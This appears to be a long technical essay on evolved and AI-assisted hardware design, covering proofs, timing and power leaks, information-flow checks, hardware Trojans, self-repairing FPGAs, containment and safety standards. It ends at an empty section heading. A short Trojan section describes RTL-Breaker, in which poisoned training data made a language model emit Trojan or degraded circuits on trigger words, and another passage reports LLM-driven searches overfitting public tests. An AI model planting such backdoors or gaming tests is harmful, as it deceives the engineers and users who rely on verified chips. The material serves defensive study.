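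A proof can establish that a design has a stated property even if nobody can explain how the design works, and an explanation can't replace that proof. Engineers can understand every stage of a divider and still overlook one pair of numbers for which it fails. A completed SAT proof that the divider is correct for all inputs rules out any such pair.

But a proof covers only the model, and when Thompson and Layzell simulated the tone discriminator's logic, it could not distinguish the tones. To account for physical effects outside the model, engineers need to either understand some of the mechanism or measure the circuit in all the conditions that matter. A proof also doesn't cover properties that nobody specified, and most of the security risks below involve such properties.

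### Systems that compute by an unknown method

Sekanina (2005) asks in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem* whether a device like the tone discriminator should count as a computing mechanism. He later presented the argument to philosophers in *Evolved Computing Devices and the Implementation Problem* (2007).

An engineer who designs a counter starts with an abstract model in which the counter moves from state 0 to state 1, then to state 2 and so on, and then chooses voltages to represent those states. When a search evolves a counter on unusual hardware, people specify only the counter's inputs and outputs. The device must store the count, but nobody has chosen which physical quantity stores it, and it may be impossible to find out.

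Sekanina compares ordinary processors, brains and evolved devices. People specify a processor's behaviour and have an abstract model of it before they build the processor. Nobody specified the brain's behaviour or had a model of it beforehand. People specify an evolved device's behaviour and can build the device, but they have no model of how it works.

Whether such a device computes depends on the definition. It is a computing mechanism if the definition requires only digital inputs and outputs whose meaning people fixed in advance, but not if its physical states must also correspond to the states of an abstract model. Sekanina's thesis concludes that evolved systems do not qualify as computing mechanisms.

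That conclusion is too broad. A multiplier evolved with CGP is made of gates whose states have a known meaning, so it has a model from the start. The argument is stronger for devices evolved directly in physical materials, but even there it shows only that the search doesn't provide a model. People may find one later, as Thompson and Layzell partly did. Sekanina accepts this but replies that success isn't guaranteed, citing a physics experiment that, in his account, used behaviour impossible under current theories. His argument doesn't need this claim. If an experiment did produce such behaviour, the theories would be incomplete and physicists could revise them.

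For engineers, the more useful part of his work concerns what identifies a design. In his own low-temperature experiments, the score of an unchanged configuration changed with the temperature. One can regard this as a single circuit with two scores, or as one string of bits that produces a different circuit in each environment. Either way, engineers need a record of the chip and the conditions, as well as the saved configuration file, to fully describe what they tested.

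### What language models leave behind

A search driven by a language model seems to avoid much of this difficulty, because its candidates are readable code and the system can store every version. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to examine where improvements came from. It covers 121 runs of 100 rounds each from four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The tasks were in mathematics and competitive programming, so the results may differ for hardware.

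The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits that altered a program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in outside code were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

Much of the gain could be achieved without a new idea. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and used a conventional optimiser to adjust their numerical settings, with only 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the final result of the whole run. Someone who saw only the final score might have thought the later rounds had discovered something new.

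The score could also be a poor measure of quality. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programming solutions on private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that the solutions had improved on the public tests but not the private ones.

The records do make a review practical. The final program was typically only four to six generations from the starting code, so a reviewer could read every change in its ancestry. Changes to RTL are at least visible in the text, so reviewers of evolved RTL could do the same and reverse one change at a time to see which mattered. Thompson and Layzell, by contrast, had to search for the important ancestor in a run of thousands of generations and then found no difference in the logic diagram.

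Asking a language model to explain each change is less dependable. Pelleriti and colleagues had a model sort edits into nine types and compared its labels with a person's on 200 edits. The full set of labels matched for 74.5% of those edits. Explaining why a circuit change works is probably harder than naming its type, so a model's explanation needs its own test.

### Inputs the specification leaves open

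Specifications often leave some behaviour undefined. Suppose a chip has a two-bit mode signal, with 00 for normal use, 01 for testing and 10 for servicing. No mode uses 11. A lock should open only in service mode, so the correct logic is "first bit is 1 and second bit is 0", which takes two gates. If the specification doesn't cover 11, an optimiser can save both gates by connecting the lock directly to the first bit.

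| Mode signal | Required | Two-gate version | Direct connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| 01 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| 10 | Open | Open | Open |
| 11 | Not stated | Closed | Open |

An equivalence check that assumes 11 never occurs will pass both versions. But a fault elsewhere on the chip might produce 11, which would open the lock. Requiring a safe output for every possible input, including the unused ones, fixes this but adds two gates.

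Conventional synthesis tools also exploit such gaps, which engineers call "don't cares" and normally declare. When a search scores candidates with a testbench, every untested input is in effect a don't care, even if nobody intended it. Attackers could also hide malicious functions in these gaps. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) proposes a way to detect one kind.

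A specification can also leave physical conditions open. NASA Tech Briefs' *Polymorphic Electronic Circuits* (2004) describes an evolved gate that computes AND at 27 °C and OR at 125 °C. According to Sekanina, it has six transistors, as many as an ordinary AND or OR gate, so counting transistors would not reveal its second function. The group that evolved this gate has fabricated one that changes function with the supply voltage.

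These researchers wanted gates with two functions and were not designing an attack. One use suggested in NASA Tech Briefs is a hidden authentication signal that appears only at certain voltages and temperatures. But the work shows that evolution can produce a circuit of ordinary size whose function changes outside the tested conditions. It is unknown whether a search would produce a harmful function of this kind by accident.

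### Correct answers that leak secrets

Two circuits can give the same answers while one reveals a secret through its timing. For example, a lock might compare a four-digit entry with a stored code, one digit per clock cycle. The safe version checks all four digits and always takes four cycles. A faster version stops at the first wrong digit. Both accept and reject the same entries, but anyone who can measure the delay in the faster version learns how many leading digits were right.

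A search that rewards average speed will favour the leaking version. For random entries, it takes on average

$$1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 \approx 1.1 \text{ cycles}$$

because it reaches the second digit only one time in ten, the third one time in a hundred and the fourth one time in a thousand. The optimiser would score it as more than three times as fast as the safe version.

How engineers set up equivalence checking affects whether it detects the timing leak. If the miter compares every signal in every cycle, it will detect that the fast version finishes early. But engineers who want a faster circuit usually allow the timing to change and compare the answers only when each circuit has finished, so the leaking version passes. If the golden reference leaks, even the strict comparison will pass a candidate that leaks in the same way.

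Power consumption can also reveal information, because it varies with the data. Two multipliers with the same outputs may draw very different amounts of power for the same numbers, and equivalence checking won't detect the difference.

### Checking where information can flow

Information-flow checks look for leakage directly. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, start from a property called non-interference. For a circuit without memory, whose output is $f$, with public inputs $p$ and secret inputs $s$, it requires

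$$f(p,s) = f(p,s') \quad \text{for every } p,\ s \text{ and } s'$$

Changing the secret must never change the output an outsider can see. A tool can check this by giving two copies of the circuit the same public inputs, letting their secrets differ, and looking for any difference in the visible output. This resembles a miter, but it compares the design with itself, so it needs no golden reference.

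Engineers have to choose the visible output carefully. A lock's accept signal must depend on the secret code, or the lock would be useless, so it always violates the rule. The signal that marks the end of the comparison should not depend on the code. In the safe version, this signal always arrives after four cycles, so it passes the check. In the faster version, its arrival time depends on the code, so it fails. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) makes the same distinction, checking the data signal for leaked values and the signal that marks the data as valid for leaked timing.

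Checking only the values in a design is not enough to show that it is secure, because a secret could also change the number of clock cycles it takes. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) reported that the security verification then standard in industry tracked only values and did not model this effect on timing.

Comparing two copies can be slow for a large processor, so engineers often use taint tracking instead. A tool adds a marker, or taint bit, to every signal. It marks the secret inputs and then calculates during simulation which other signals the secret might affect. For an AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and taint bits $a^t$ and $b^t$, the precise rule for the output's taint bit is

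$$y^t = (a^t \land b^t) \lor (a^t \land b) \lor (a \land b^t)$$

If $a$ is secret and $b$ is a public 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about $a$, so the tool leaves it unmarked. A cruder rule marks the output whenever either input is marked, which takes less logic but raises more false alarms.

Even precise rules for each gate can raise false alarms, because they don't account for how signals are related. The combination $(c \land d) \land (\lnot c \land d)$ is always 0, but a tracker that examines each gate separately may still report that a secret $c$ affects it. Taint tracking catches every real flow in the runs it simulates, but it doesn't cover inputs that nobody tried.

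The precise rules slow simulation. Fan and colleagues found that the leading earlier tool made it about 144 times slower on a large open-source processor. Their method begins with crude rules and refines them only where they cause a false alarm, using a solver to choose the smallest set of refinements. Across several open-source RISC-V processors, it reduced the average slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times without losing the older tool's precision.

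That makes information-flow tests practical in an evolutionary search, though probably only for the leading candidates, because the refined rules apply to only one design. None of the processors in the study was evolved. The method also analyzes only RTL, which doesn't describe electric currents, so to look for leakage through power, engineers still have to simulate the gates in detail or measure the finished chip while changing only the secret.

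### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a malicious function hidden in a chip, and it may stay inactive until a rare event triggers it. In a conventional design, a reviewer can suspect logic that has no obvious purpose, but in an evolved circuit much of the harmless logic may have no obvious purpose either.

Trojans could enter an evolved design by several routes, and the evidence for them differs.

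| Route | Evidence | Why the search might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A language model trained on poisoned examples | Demonstrated in experiments | The circuit can pass ordinary functional tests |
| A block from a component library | A recognised threat in conventional design; an extension to evolved designs is conjecture | The search may copy the block without being able to look inside it |
| The evaluator | Conjecture | A corrupted score could reward the hidden function |

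The best evidence concerns language models. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes RTL-Breaker, an experiment in which researchers planted examples in a model's training data so that it produced Trojans or poor circuits when a prompt contained certain words. In one case, the model replaced a fast adder with a slow one. Both compute the same sums, so an equivalence check of their outputs would pass the slow adder, but a timing check could expose it.

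Companies may be exposed to this because, as *RTLGuard* (2026) notes, chip designers may rely on models that outsiders have adapted for RTL and whose full training history nobody can verify. Benchmarks give little protection because, as *SafeTune* (2026) points out, RTLLM and VerilogEval measure only functional correctness. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) says malicious circuitry can survive functional verification and may be impossible to fix after manufacture. All three papers are about defences, and their attacks took place in research settings.

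Third-party blocks are an older concern, and *Design for Assurance* (2023) applies functional verification tools to them. An optimiser that builds designs from large ready-made blocks would inherit whatever they contain. A search that rewards smaller area might remove a Trojan made of separate gates, since those gates take up area without improving the score, but it can't remove one inside a block it isn't allowed to change.

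An equivalence proof would catch a Trojan that gives a wrong output for even one allowed input, if the proof includes the full contents of the block and enough clock cycles. The proof would miss a Trojan that only leaks information through timing or power, or one that the supplier left out of the block's model.

The evaluator deserves as much protection as the design files. Somebody who controlled it could hide a failed security check or favour designs with an unwanted behaviour, which the search would then produce. Ordinary mistakes in evaluators already have such effects, but deliberate sabotage remains hypothetical. Having different people repeat the final checks with separate software would protect against both.

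Comparing a finished chip with its intended layout would not reveal a Trojan introduced by any of these routes. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) used microscope images to make this comparison on real chips from four generations of manufacturing technology. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the method missed some changes on the smallest chips. More importantly for evolved designs, it relies on the original layout being harmless. If a Trojan entered during the search, the chip would match its layout and still contain the Trojan.

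### One flaw in every unit

A design flaw is present in every chip built from that design, so all of them can fail together. Suppose a company sells 10,000 controllers. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of failing from a manufacturing defect, about ten will fail, probably at different times. If instead there is a 0.1% chance that the shared design fails on an input they all receive, probably none will fail, but all 10,000 could. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but a repair service that can handle ten scattered failures may be unable to handle 10,000 at once.

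An attacker who finds a flaw in one unit can use it against other units with the same design. Domenic Forte of the University of Florida told Tom's Hardware that AI could spread a copied design or infringed patent "across thousands of chips before anyone notices". He was discussing intellectual property, but a security flaw in a shared circuit would spread in the same way.

Safety systems sometimes run three identical units and take a majority vote. This protects against one unit breaking, but not against a flaw in the design, because all three units will contain the same wrong logic and give the same wrong answer.

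Using different designs can reduce the risk, and an evolutionary search can supply several from separate runs. If each of two designs had an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that both had one would be 0.01%. In practice the chances aren't fully independent, because two searches that use the same faulty reference or the same incomplete tests can produce circuits that look different but make the same mistake. Every extra design also needs its own verification. Reconfigurable hardware can at least be corrected after sale, but it brings its own security problems.

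Another option is to pair the evolved circuit with a much simpler one that people designed and can prove correct. The simple circuit monitors the output and switches the machine to a safe state if the output breaks a limit. This contains the damage from many failures that nobody foresaw, including those that affect every unit, as long as the failure shows up in the output. It does not protect against an evolved circuit that leaks a secret while giving the right answers.

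## What if the hardware goes on changing after it is deployed?

A device can carry its own optimiser and go on evolving in service. Such a device has no final design to approve before production, so engineers have to approve the process of change, including what the optimiser may alter and how the device checks each new version. Testing every possible version in advance is impractical even for small circuits. A motor controller with a 33-bit encoding, for example, has about 8.6 billion possible configurations.

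### Why a device might evolve in service

Radiation is one way hardware can change after it is deployed. A particle can flip a stored bit, an error called a single-event upset, and in many FPGAs the stored bits define the circuit. The usual remedy is scrubbing, in which the device periodically reads its configuration memory and corrects it. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) points out that scrubbing doesn't correct errors in on-chip data or registers.

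Scrubbing is better than evolution for fixing a flipped configuration bit because it is quick and restores a design that engineers have already checked. Evolution is more useful when part of the chip is permanently broken and the original configuration no longer works. Engineers can still prepare for some of this damage in advance. If a circuit needs ten of a chip's eleven columns, they can store eleven configurations, each leaving a different column unused, and verify them all before launch. Evolution is then needed only for damage that none of the stored configurations avoids.

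Ageing is a second reason to change hardware after it is deployed. *Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024) describes an FPGA filter for sensor signals. As the sensor's electronics age, the signals change, and a genetic algorithm adjusts the filter until its output matches the original again. The adjustment took less than a minute. The search changes only the filter's parameters, so engineers can restrict each one to a range they have tested, which makes the device much easier to approve than one that rewires its gates.

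A device may also have to adapt to new inputs or to a loss of computing resources. In *Adapting Hardware Systems by Means of Multi-Objective Evolution*, Kaufmann (2013) argues that evolution can follow gradual changes but has to start almost from scratch after a sudden one. His method therefore keeps a varied set of circuits in reserve, loads the one closest to the new requirements and continues evolving from there.

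Adaptation to new inputs is the hardest of these uses to approve. A repaired circuit should do what it did before the damage, so the device can compare its outputs with stored answers. When the inputs change, the right answers may not have been written down yet.

### An FPGA that repaired its own controllers

Deepanjali and Sk (2022), in *Self Healing Controllers to Mitigate SEU in the Control Path of FPGA*, used evolution to repair controllers, the circuits that determine what the rest of a chip does next. One flipped bit in a controller can have serious effects. In their robot example, 00 means "inspect the surroundings" and 10 means "move to the target", so flipping the first bit starts the wrong task.

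They chose a type of FPGA common in avionics and military equipment. The search couldn't alter the chip's encrypted configuration, so they built a smaller reconfigurable circuit inside the chip. This was a grid of cells with switches that selected each cell's inputs and function. A genetic algorithm, running as a circuit on the same FPGA, changed the bits that set the switches. An error detector compared the controller's behaviour with correct values in memory and started the search when they differed.

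Deepanjali and Sk injected single and multiple bit flips into the selection lines, and also held lines at 0 or 1. They did this electronically, without exposing the chip to radiation. They report that the system corrected every type of fault they injected. These are the results for faults in the lines that select a cell's inputs:

| Controller | Bits in the encoding | Generations with no fault | Generations after a single flip | Generations with a line stuck at 0 |
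|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 14 | 74 | 28–146 | 37–169 |
| Quadrature decoder (senses a wheel's direction) | 28 | 120 | 111–183 | 121–311 |
| Brushless motor | 33 | 292 | 207–419 | 101–603 |
| RISC-V processor | 144 | 876 | 345–1,339 | 578–2,356 |

Repairing a circuit took roughly as many generations as evolving it with no fault present, so the search seems to have gained little from the parts that still worked. The paper also gives averages, but most are exactly halfway between the smallest and largest values, so they don't show how long a typical repair took.

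Deepanjali and Sk plot the recovery times from 30 runs but don't list the values. They report that recovery was about 30% faster on average than when a processor ran the genetic algorithm. They also cite two earlier systems. One repaired small parity and multiplier circuits in an average of 1.83 seconds with 94% accuracy, and the other, from NASA's Ames Research Center, took 45 hours.

The reported designs used between 4 and 121 lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic blocks, and between 12% and 76% of the available flash memory. Deepanjali and Sk claim a 7.5-fold reduction in lookup tables compared with a standard reconfigurable grid, but in their own measurements the number fell by only 30–40% for the three smaller controllers and rose by 16% for the RISC-V one.

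The test for a successful repair was weak because the search stopped when a candidate matched the stored answer for the current input. The motor controller has six valid inputs, so a "repaired" version could still be wrong for the other five. The error detector would catch each mistake when that input arrived, but this would trigger a new search and interrupt the motor. The search also left out the inputs 000 and 111, which the motor's position sensors don't normally produce. A broken sensor wire could produce them, and nobody had specified what the controller should then do.

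The scoring also weakens the experiment as evidence for evolution. As Deepanjali and Sk describe it, the memory held both the expected configuration and the expected output, and a candidate scored higher the more bits it shared with them. A chip that already stores the right configuration can simply load it. If permanent damage required a different configuration, this score would steer the search away from it.

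The genetic algorithm shared the chip with the controller, so it was also exposed to faults. Deepanjali and Sk acknowledge that such a fault could misdirect the repair, and they leave protecting the algorithm to future work.

A neural network trained in advance might replace the search. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) notes that evolution must repeat its full computation for every circuit, while a trained network can repair new faults directly. The network achieved over 99.99% recovery on patterns of flipped bits up to five times larger than those in its training. Like evolved repairs, its repairs would still need checking before use.

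### Has any such system entered service?

There appears to be no documented case of hardware that evolves in operational service, although a military or commercial operator might not publish one. Spacecraft are an obvious place to look because their chips are hard to replace. *Evolvable Hardware for Space Applications*, a survey of research at NASA Ames, includes work on fault tolerance for programmable chips. ISI's *RHinO* project announced, as a planned extension, design tools that would let an FPGA evolve around latch-up, a fault in which radiation triggers an abnormally high current.

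*On-Orbit Flight Results from the Reconfigurable Cibola Flight Experiment Satellite (CFESat)* (Caffrey, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a satellite launched in March 2007 to demonstrate FPGA-based computing in space. A reconfigurable chip doesn't have to evolve, because engineers can design and test each new configuration on the ground and then send it to the satellite.

### Containing a circuit that changes

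Without a record from service, approval has to rest largely on containment. Suppose that a motor controller evolves to work around damage. Engineers could contain it in five steps:

1. They put the checker, the monitor, the fallback and the switch between circuits in a fixed region that evolution can't alter. The rules fixed in advance belong there too. A separate chip with its own power supply is safer than part of the same FPGA, because one fault could disable everything on a shared chip.
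2. The optimiser tries its candidates on a copy of the circuit that has no connection to the motor.
3. The checker tests each finalist before the device can switch to it. With three inputs, there are only eight combinations to try. The RISC-V controller has ten inputs and 1,024 combinations, which would take about a millisecond at one microsecond each. Running these tests slightly faster than the normal clock speed leaves some margin for delays.
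4. A simple monitor, which engineers have proved correct, watches the outputs in service. It might check that the motor stays below its speed limit and that two transistors never switch on together and short-circuit the power supply.
5. If the monitor detects a violation, the device switches to a fallback configuration that engineers verified before production. The fallback might run the motor slowly or bring it to a stop.

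The second step is difficult when the purpose is repair. A copy elsewhere on the chip doesn't contain the damage, so a candidate that works there may fail in the damaged region. The device can instead run the motor with the fallback while it tests candidates in the damaged region. The NASA Ames system used two boards this way, and one operated while the other evolved.

Containment also has to be fast enough. The time left for the machine to reach a safe condition is

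$$t_{\text{left}} = t_{\text{hazard}} - t_{\text{detect}} - t_{\text{switch}}$$

Suppose detection takes 5 ms and switching takes 20 ms. If a hazard develops in 50 ms, 25 ms remain, which is enough to stop a motor that needs 15 ms but not one that needs 30 ms. If the hazard develops in 20 ms, the fallback takes over 5 ms after the harm occurs.

Engineers can sometimes switch faster by keeping the fallback running alongside the evolved circuit. If switching then takes 1 ms, the 20 ms hazard leaves 14 ms. Otherwise they need a physical safeguard, such as a current limiter, that acts without waiting for detection, or they must exclude that function from evolution.

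The calculation must use worst-case times, because a monitor that usually responds in 5 ms but occasionally takes 35 ms would sometimes miss even the 50 ms deadline. The search for a repair can't fit within this deadline. Searching 1,339 generations of 100 candidates, at one microsecond per candidate, takes 134 ms, so the fallback must already be in control while the search runs.

A sensitive monitor can trigger the fallback unnecessarily. If it checks the outputs 1,000 times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, this will happen about every 17 minutes. Waiting for two bad readings in a row removes most false alarms if they occur independently, but it delays detection by a millisecond. The fallback also needs the machine's current state, because a controller that starts as if the motor were stationary could do damage when the motor is running at full speed.

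### Circuits that report their own faults

A monitor that checks only limits will miss an output that is wrong but within them. A self-checking circuit catches some of these errors by raising an error signal when an internal fault makes its output wrong. The standard way to build one is to duplicate the circuit and compare the outputs of the two copies, which more than doubles its size.

Engineers define the guarantee for a stated set of faults. A circuit is self-testing if every fault in the set triggers the error signal for at least one normal input. It is fault-secure if every wrong output caused by a fault in the set comes with an error signal. A totally self-checking circuit has both properties.

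Garvie and Thompson, in *Low Overhead Self-Checking Combinational and Sequential Circuits Designed by Evolution*, evolved self-checking circuits in simulation. The finished circuits don't change in service. The search started from a conventional circuit and ranked candidates first by whether they did their job, then by how well they detected faults, and finally by size. To measure fault detection, the simulator held each gate's output at 0 and then at 1, one gate at a time.

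The evolved circuits detected every such single fault in the logic that produced the outputs, on all eight benchmarks. On average, checking took 42% as much extra logic as duplication would have, compared with 73% for the best earlier designs. One evolved circuit has five gates for its outputs and four for checking, whereas duplication would have added 12. It saves gates by feeding some outputs into others, so errors spread to where the checking logic can detect them.

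The guarantee for that circuit doesn't cover its error signal. If a fault holds the signal at 0, the circuit can never report an error. Garvie and Husbands (2019) solved this problem in *Automatic Synthesis of Totally Self-Checking Circuits* with two error wires that must always carry opposite values. If a fault holds one wire at 0, the two match as soon as the other carries 0, and the match signals an error.

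The evolved circuits detect any single fault that holds a gate's input or output at 0 or 1, including faults in the checking logic. Their overhead averaged 23% of that for duplication, compared with 69% for the best earlier designs. For one circuit with 18 gates and ten outputs, evolution added ten gates where duplication would have added 72. Of those 72 gates, 54 would only compare outputs, so the saving is largest for small circuits with many outputs. For the largest circuit, with 64 gates, the overhead was 40% of that for duplication.

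The guarantee applies only if faults arrive one at a time and every normal input occurs between one fault and the next. Suppose one copy of a duplicated circuit has a fault that matters only for a rare input. If the same fault appears in the other copy before that input arrives, both copies will give the same wrong answer and the comparison will detect nothing. A motor's controller receives all its inputs on every turn of the motor, but an emergency-stop circuit may go years without receiving the input that matters. Running test inputs every time the machine starts would help.

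The guarantee also doesn't cover timing faults, short circuits between wires, or a particle strike that affects several gates at once. The error signal also doesn't reveal design mistakes, such as a wrong truth table.

Evolving these circuits took up to two weeks on 150 processors, and the effort grows exponentially with circuit size. Merten, Huhn and Drechsler describe a less complete way to protect larger circuits in *A Hardware-based Evolutionary Algorithm with Multi-Objective Optimization Operators*. Before production, their search looks for groups of storage elements that always hold equal values in certain states. A small added circuit then signals a fault if the values differ in one of those states. They report that the search was over 1,200 times faster than an earlier method based on formal proofs, while protecting circuits about as well.

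### Reconfiguration as a defence, and as a way in

*On the feasibility of using evolvable hardware for hardware Trojan detection and prevention* (Labafniya, Picek and colleagues, 2020) proposes evolving part of a chip while it is in service to defeat hardware Trojans, which are malicious functions hidden in the chip. Engineers replace a small, sensitive part of the design with a reconfigurable grid. Whenever that part is idle, a genetic algorithm searches for a new configuration that matches a truth table in memory. It tests candidates on the real hardware, Trojan included, so a successful candidate works despite the Trojan.

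The main example was a memory-control signal with three inputs, so a perfect candidate matched all eight rows of its truth table. Evolution restored the correct outputs after a Trojan altered a connection and, in another case, after it changed a gate's function. The smallest version added 126 lookup tables, or 6–20% of the logic in four benchmark designs. A version with many more possible configurations added 4,016, which made the memory controller almost five times as large. Neither figure includes the random-number generator.

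Labafniya and colleagues acknowledge that a Trojan could act between reconfigurations or in an unprotected part of the chip. They also consider it possible, but unlikely, that an attacker could alter the truth table. The test checks only outputs, so a Trojan that leaks data by radio, or activates only after a particular sequence of inputs, can leave all eight rows correct.

Reconfiguration also gives attackers a new target. Anyone who can write to the bits that set the switches can install a malicious function after the chip leaves the factory. Deepanjali and Sk built their grid because encryption blocked access to the FPGA's own configuration. That encryption doesn't protect the grid's settings while the chip is running, so engineers have to protect them separately.

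An attacker might be able to interfere with the hardware without writing a configuration. Changing the stored answers would make the optimiser evolve the wrong function, which would then pass the check. Repeatedly triggering the error detector could keep a machine in its fallback mode. If a device adapts to its inputs, someone who controls those inputs could gradually steer its behaviour.

Manufacturers commonly digitally sign a finished configuration so that the device rejects any other version. They can't sign in advance a configuration that the device will evolve years later. The fixed region therefore has to control the only route to the switches and accept a new configuration only from its own checker. It should also let the operator turn evolution off and return to the fallback.

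### Watching designs that no longer change

The ST5 antennas and the TPU circuit stopped evolving before production. Frozen designs like these still need monitoring, because parts age and users may expose them to conditions that nobody tested. Engineers can test a sample of units every year to measure the remaining margin. Suppose a circuit must work up to 40 °C and at first makes no errors below 43 °C. If the temperature at which errors begin falls by one degree a year, the margin will be gone in three years. By tracking the decline, engineers can act before the circuit fails in service.

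When a unit fails, the incident record should include the design version, the production batch, the temperature, the supply voltage and the most recent inputs. For a circuit whose mechanism nobody knows, it should also describe the surroundings, including any equipment nearby. If devices keep evolving after deployment, the record should also include the exact configuration in use.

Service records can also put an upper limit on the estimated failure rate. If 10,000 controllers each run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the $3/N$ rule gives a rate below about one failure per 3.3 million hours, assuming that failures are independent and the rate is constant. But the records include only failures that users notice and report. If users report one in ten, the limit rises to about one per 330,000 hours.

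The manufacturer should decide before the first sale what would lead it to withdraw a design. A cracked solder joint may affect only one unit, but a logic error affects every unit of that design. Engineers can tell which kind of fault they have by repeating the recorded conditions on several undamaged units from different batches. If those units also fail, the manufacturer has to warn every user and disable the affected function until it has a replacement.

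The replacement is easiest to supply if the evolved circuit is on an FPGA, because the manufacturer can send a conventional configuration. On a fixed chip, engineers could include the original circuit as a spare, but the spare would take up more area than the evolved version saved.

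## What evidence should be required before production?

Replacing a flawed design is slow and expensive once customers have bought thousands of units, so engineers need evidence that a design is sound before production starts. Existing safety standards specify what that evidence should include for any complex chip, whether a person or a program designed it.

### What the standards ask

In aviation, the basic guidance is DO-254, which dates from April 2000, and its European equivalent, ED-80. *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, adds more specific objectives for custom chips, including FPGAs. The American regulator's version, the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), sets almost identical objectives. Neither regulator's document is compulsory, but a company that uses another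 approach has to persuade the regulator that the result is acceptable.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. Both grade hardware by risk and require more evidence at the higher grades.

| | Aviation: DO-254 with AMC 20-152A | Industry: IEC 61508 | Cars: ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition in force in October 2026 | 2000, with additions from 2020 (EU) and 2022 (US) | 2010 | 2018 |
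| Strictest grade | Level A | SIL 4 | ASIL D |
| Traceability | At levels A and B, reviewers trace the detailed design to the requirements | From safety requirements through design to tests, with more expected at higher grades | From each safety requirement to its source, its implementation and its tests |
| Independence | At levels A and B, someone independent validates the requirements | A separate person, department or organisation assesses safety, depending on the grade | Reviewers are more independent of the project at higher grades |
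| Design tools | Check the output independently, or assess and if necessary qualify the tool | More evidence for tools whose errors could enter the product | Depends on what a tool error could do and how likely engineers are to catch it |

All three are being revised. EUROCAE's *WG-128* gives 31 March 2028 as the target date for the revised ED-80. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the hardware part of the third edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The third edition of ISO 26262 is expected in 2027, according to UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024).

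None of these standards appears to have rules written for evolved designs, and the next edition of DO-254, the aviation standard, may not either. StClair (2025), in *RTCA Blog*, reports that the committee wants to keep DO-254 as independent of particular technologies as possible. UL Solutions lists artificial intelligence among the topics for the new ISO 26262, but rules for AI software running in a car wouldn't necessarily cover a circuit that AI helped design.

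The existing rules fit some evolved designs well. EASA lets a company treat a device as "simple", which requires much less paperwork, only if tests and analyses can show that it works correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behaviour". The criteria include the number of functions, clocks and internal states, but not whether anyone can explain the gate-level design. An evolved multiplier with no memory might qualify as a standalone device, though a chip made entirely of simple parts may still count as complex. Thompson's tone discriminator would not qualify, because it had no clock and its output depended on temperature and on the particular chip.

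Traceability is harder because engineers can trace a whole multiplier to the requirement that it multiply, but they can't trace each evolved gate to a reason. If they use code coverage as evidence at levels A and B, EASA also expects them to justify any code that their simulations never exercise. The designer of a conventional circuit can usually explain an unexercised branch. For an evolved circuit, engineers can instead delete the branch and repeat the equivalence check. If the circuit still matches the reference, the branch was redundant and can stay out.

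Some risks fall outside these documents. EASA's guidance leaves bit flips caused by radiation to separate rules. Genorma's summary of the new IEC 61508 hardware part refers readers to other standards for security, and StClair reports that the aviation committee has postponed cybersecurity to a later revision. A company could therefore follow all the hardware guidance and still miss an evolved circuit that leaks a secret through its timing.

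Analogue designs should get more attention soon. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has about 27 pages on semiconductors, scattered through its parts. The third edition will have a separate part of over 100 pages. According to exida, a safety consultancy, this part will extend the detailed design measures to analogue and mixed-signal chips.

### Qualify the optimiser or check its output

Any error in a design tool can end up in the product. DO-254 lets companies either qualify the tool, by building a case that it works correctly for its intended use, or check its output independently. EASA says an independent check must cover enough of the output to catch the errors the tool could introduce. Similarly, ISO 26262 doesn't require a tool to be qualified if engineers are highly likely to detect its errors.

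Checking an optimiser's output is much better than qualifying the optimiser itself. Qualification would show that the program meets its own specification, which is to return the candidate with the best score. An optimiser could do this perfectly and still return the five-gate multiplier that gets 3 × 3 wrong, if the tests used for scoring left out that input.

A design tool's good record is a poor basis for accepting the circuits it evolves. Brian Neff, an engineer at the test-equipment company Liquid Instruments, told EEWorld that AI-generated systems should earn trust as new engineers do, with close scrutiny at first and less after thousands of successful applications. That seems reasonable for drafting test plans. For evolved circuits, though, 1,000 correct designs in a row are still consistent with an error rate of 0.3%, by the $3/N$ rule. Even that figure holds only if the optimiser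 and the kind of task stay the same, and replacing the language model inside the optimiser would mean starting the count again. EASA likewise doesn't accept a design tool's history as enough to qualify it.

Engineers who don't trust the optimiser have to rely more on the checker, which can't introduce errors but can miss them. At aviation's levels A and B, they have to assess the checker as a verification tool. They can test it on circuits with known faults and repeat the check with a solver from another supplier. This work is worth doing well because the same checker can be used on thousands of designs from any optimiser.

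The choice is less clear for an evolved image filter or walking robot, since no check covers everything it might do. Qualifying the optimiser wouldn't make up for this, because nobody could show that its score measures everything that matters. So the company has to rely on physical tests, limits on use and safeguards outside the evolved part.

### A design tool that rewrites itself

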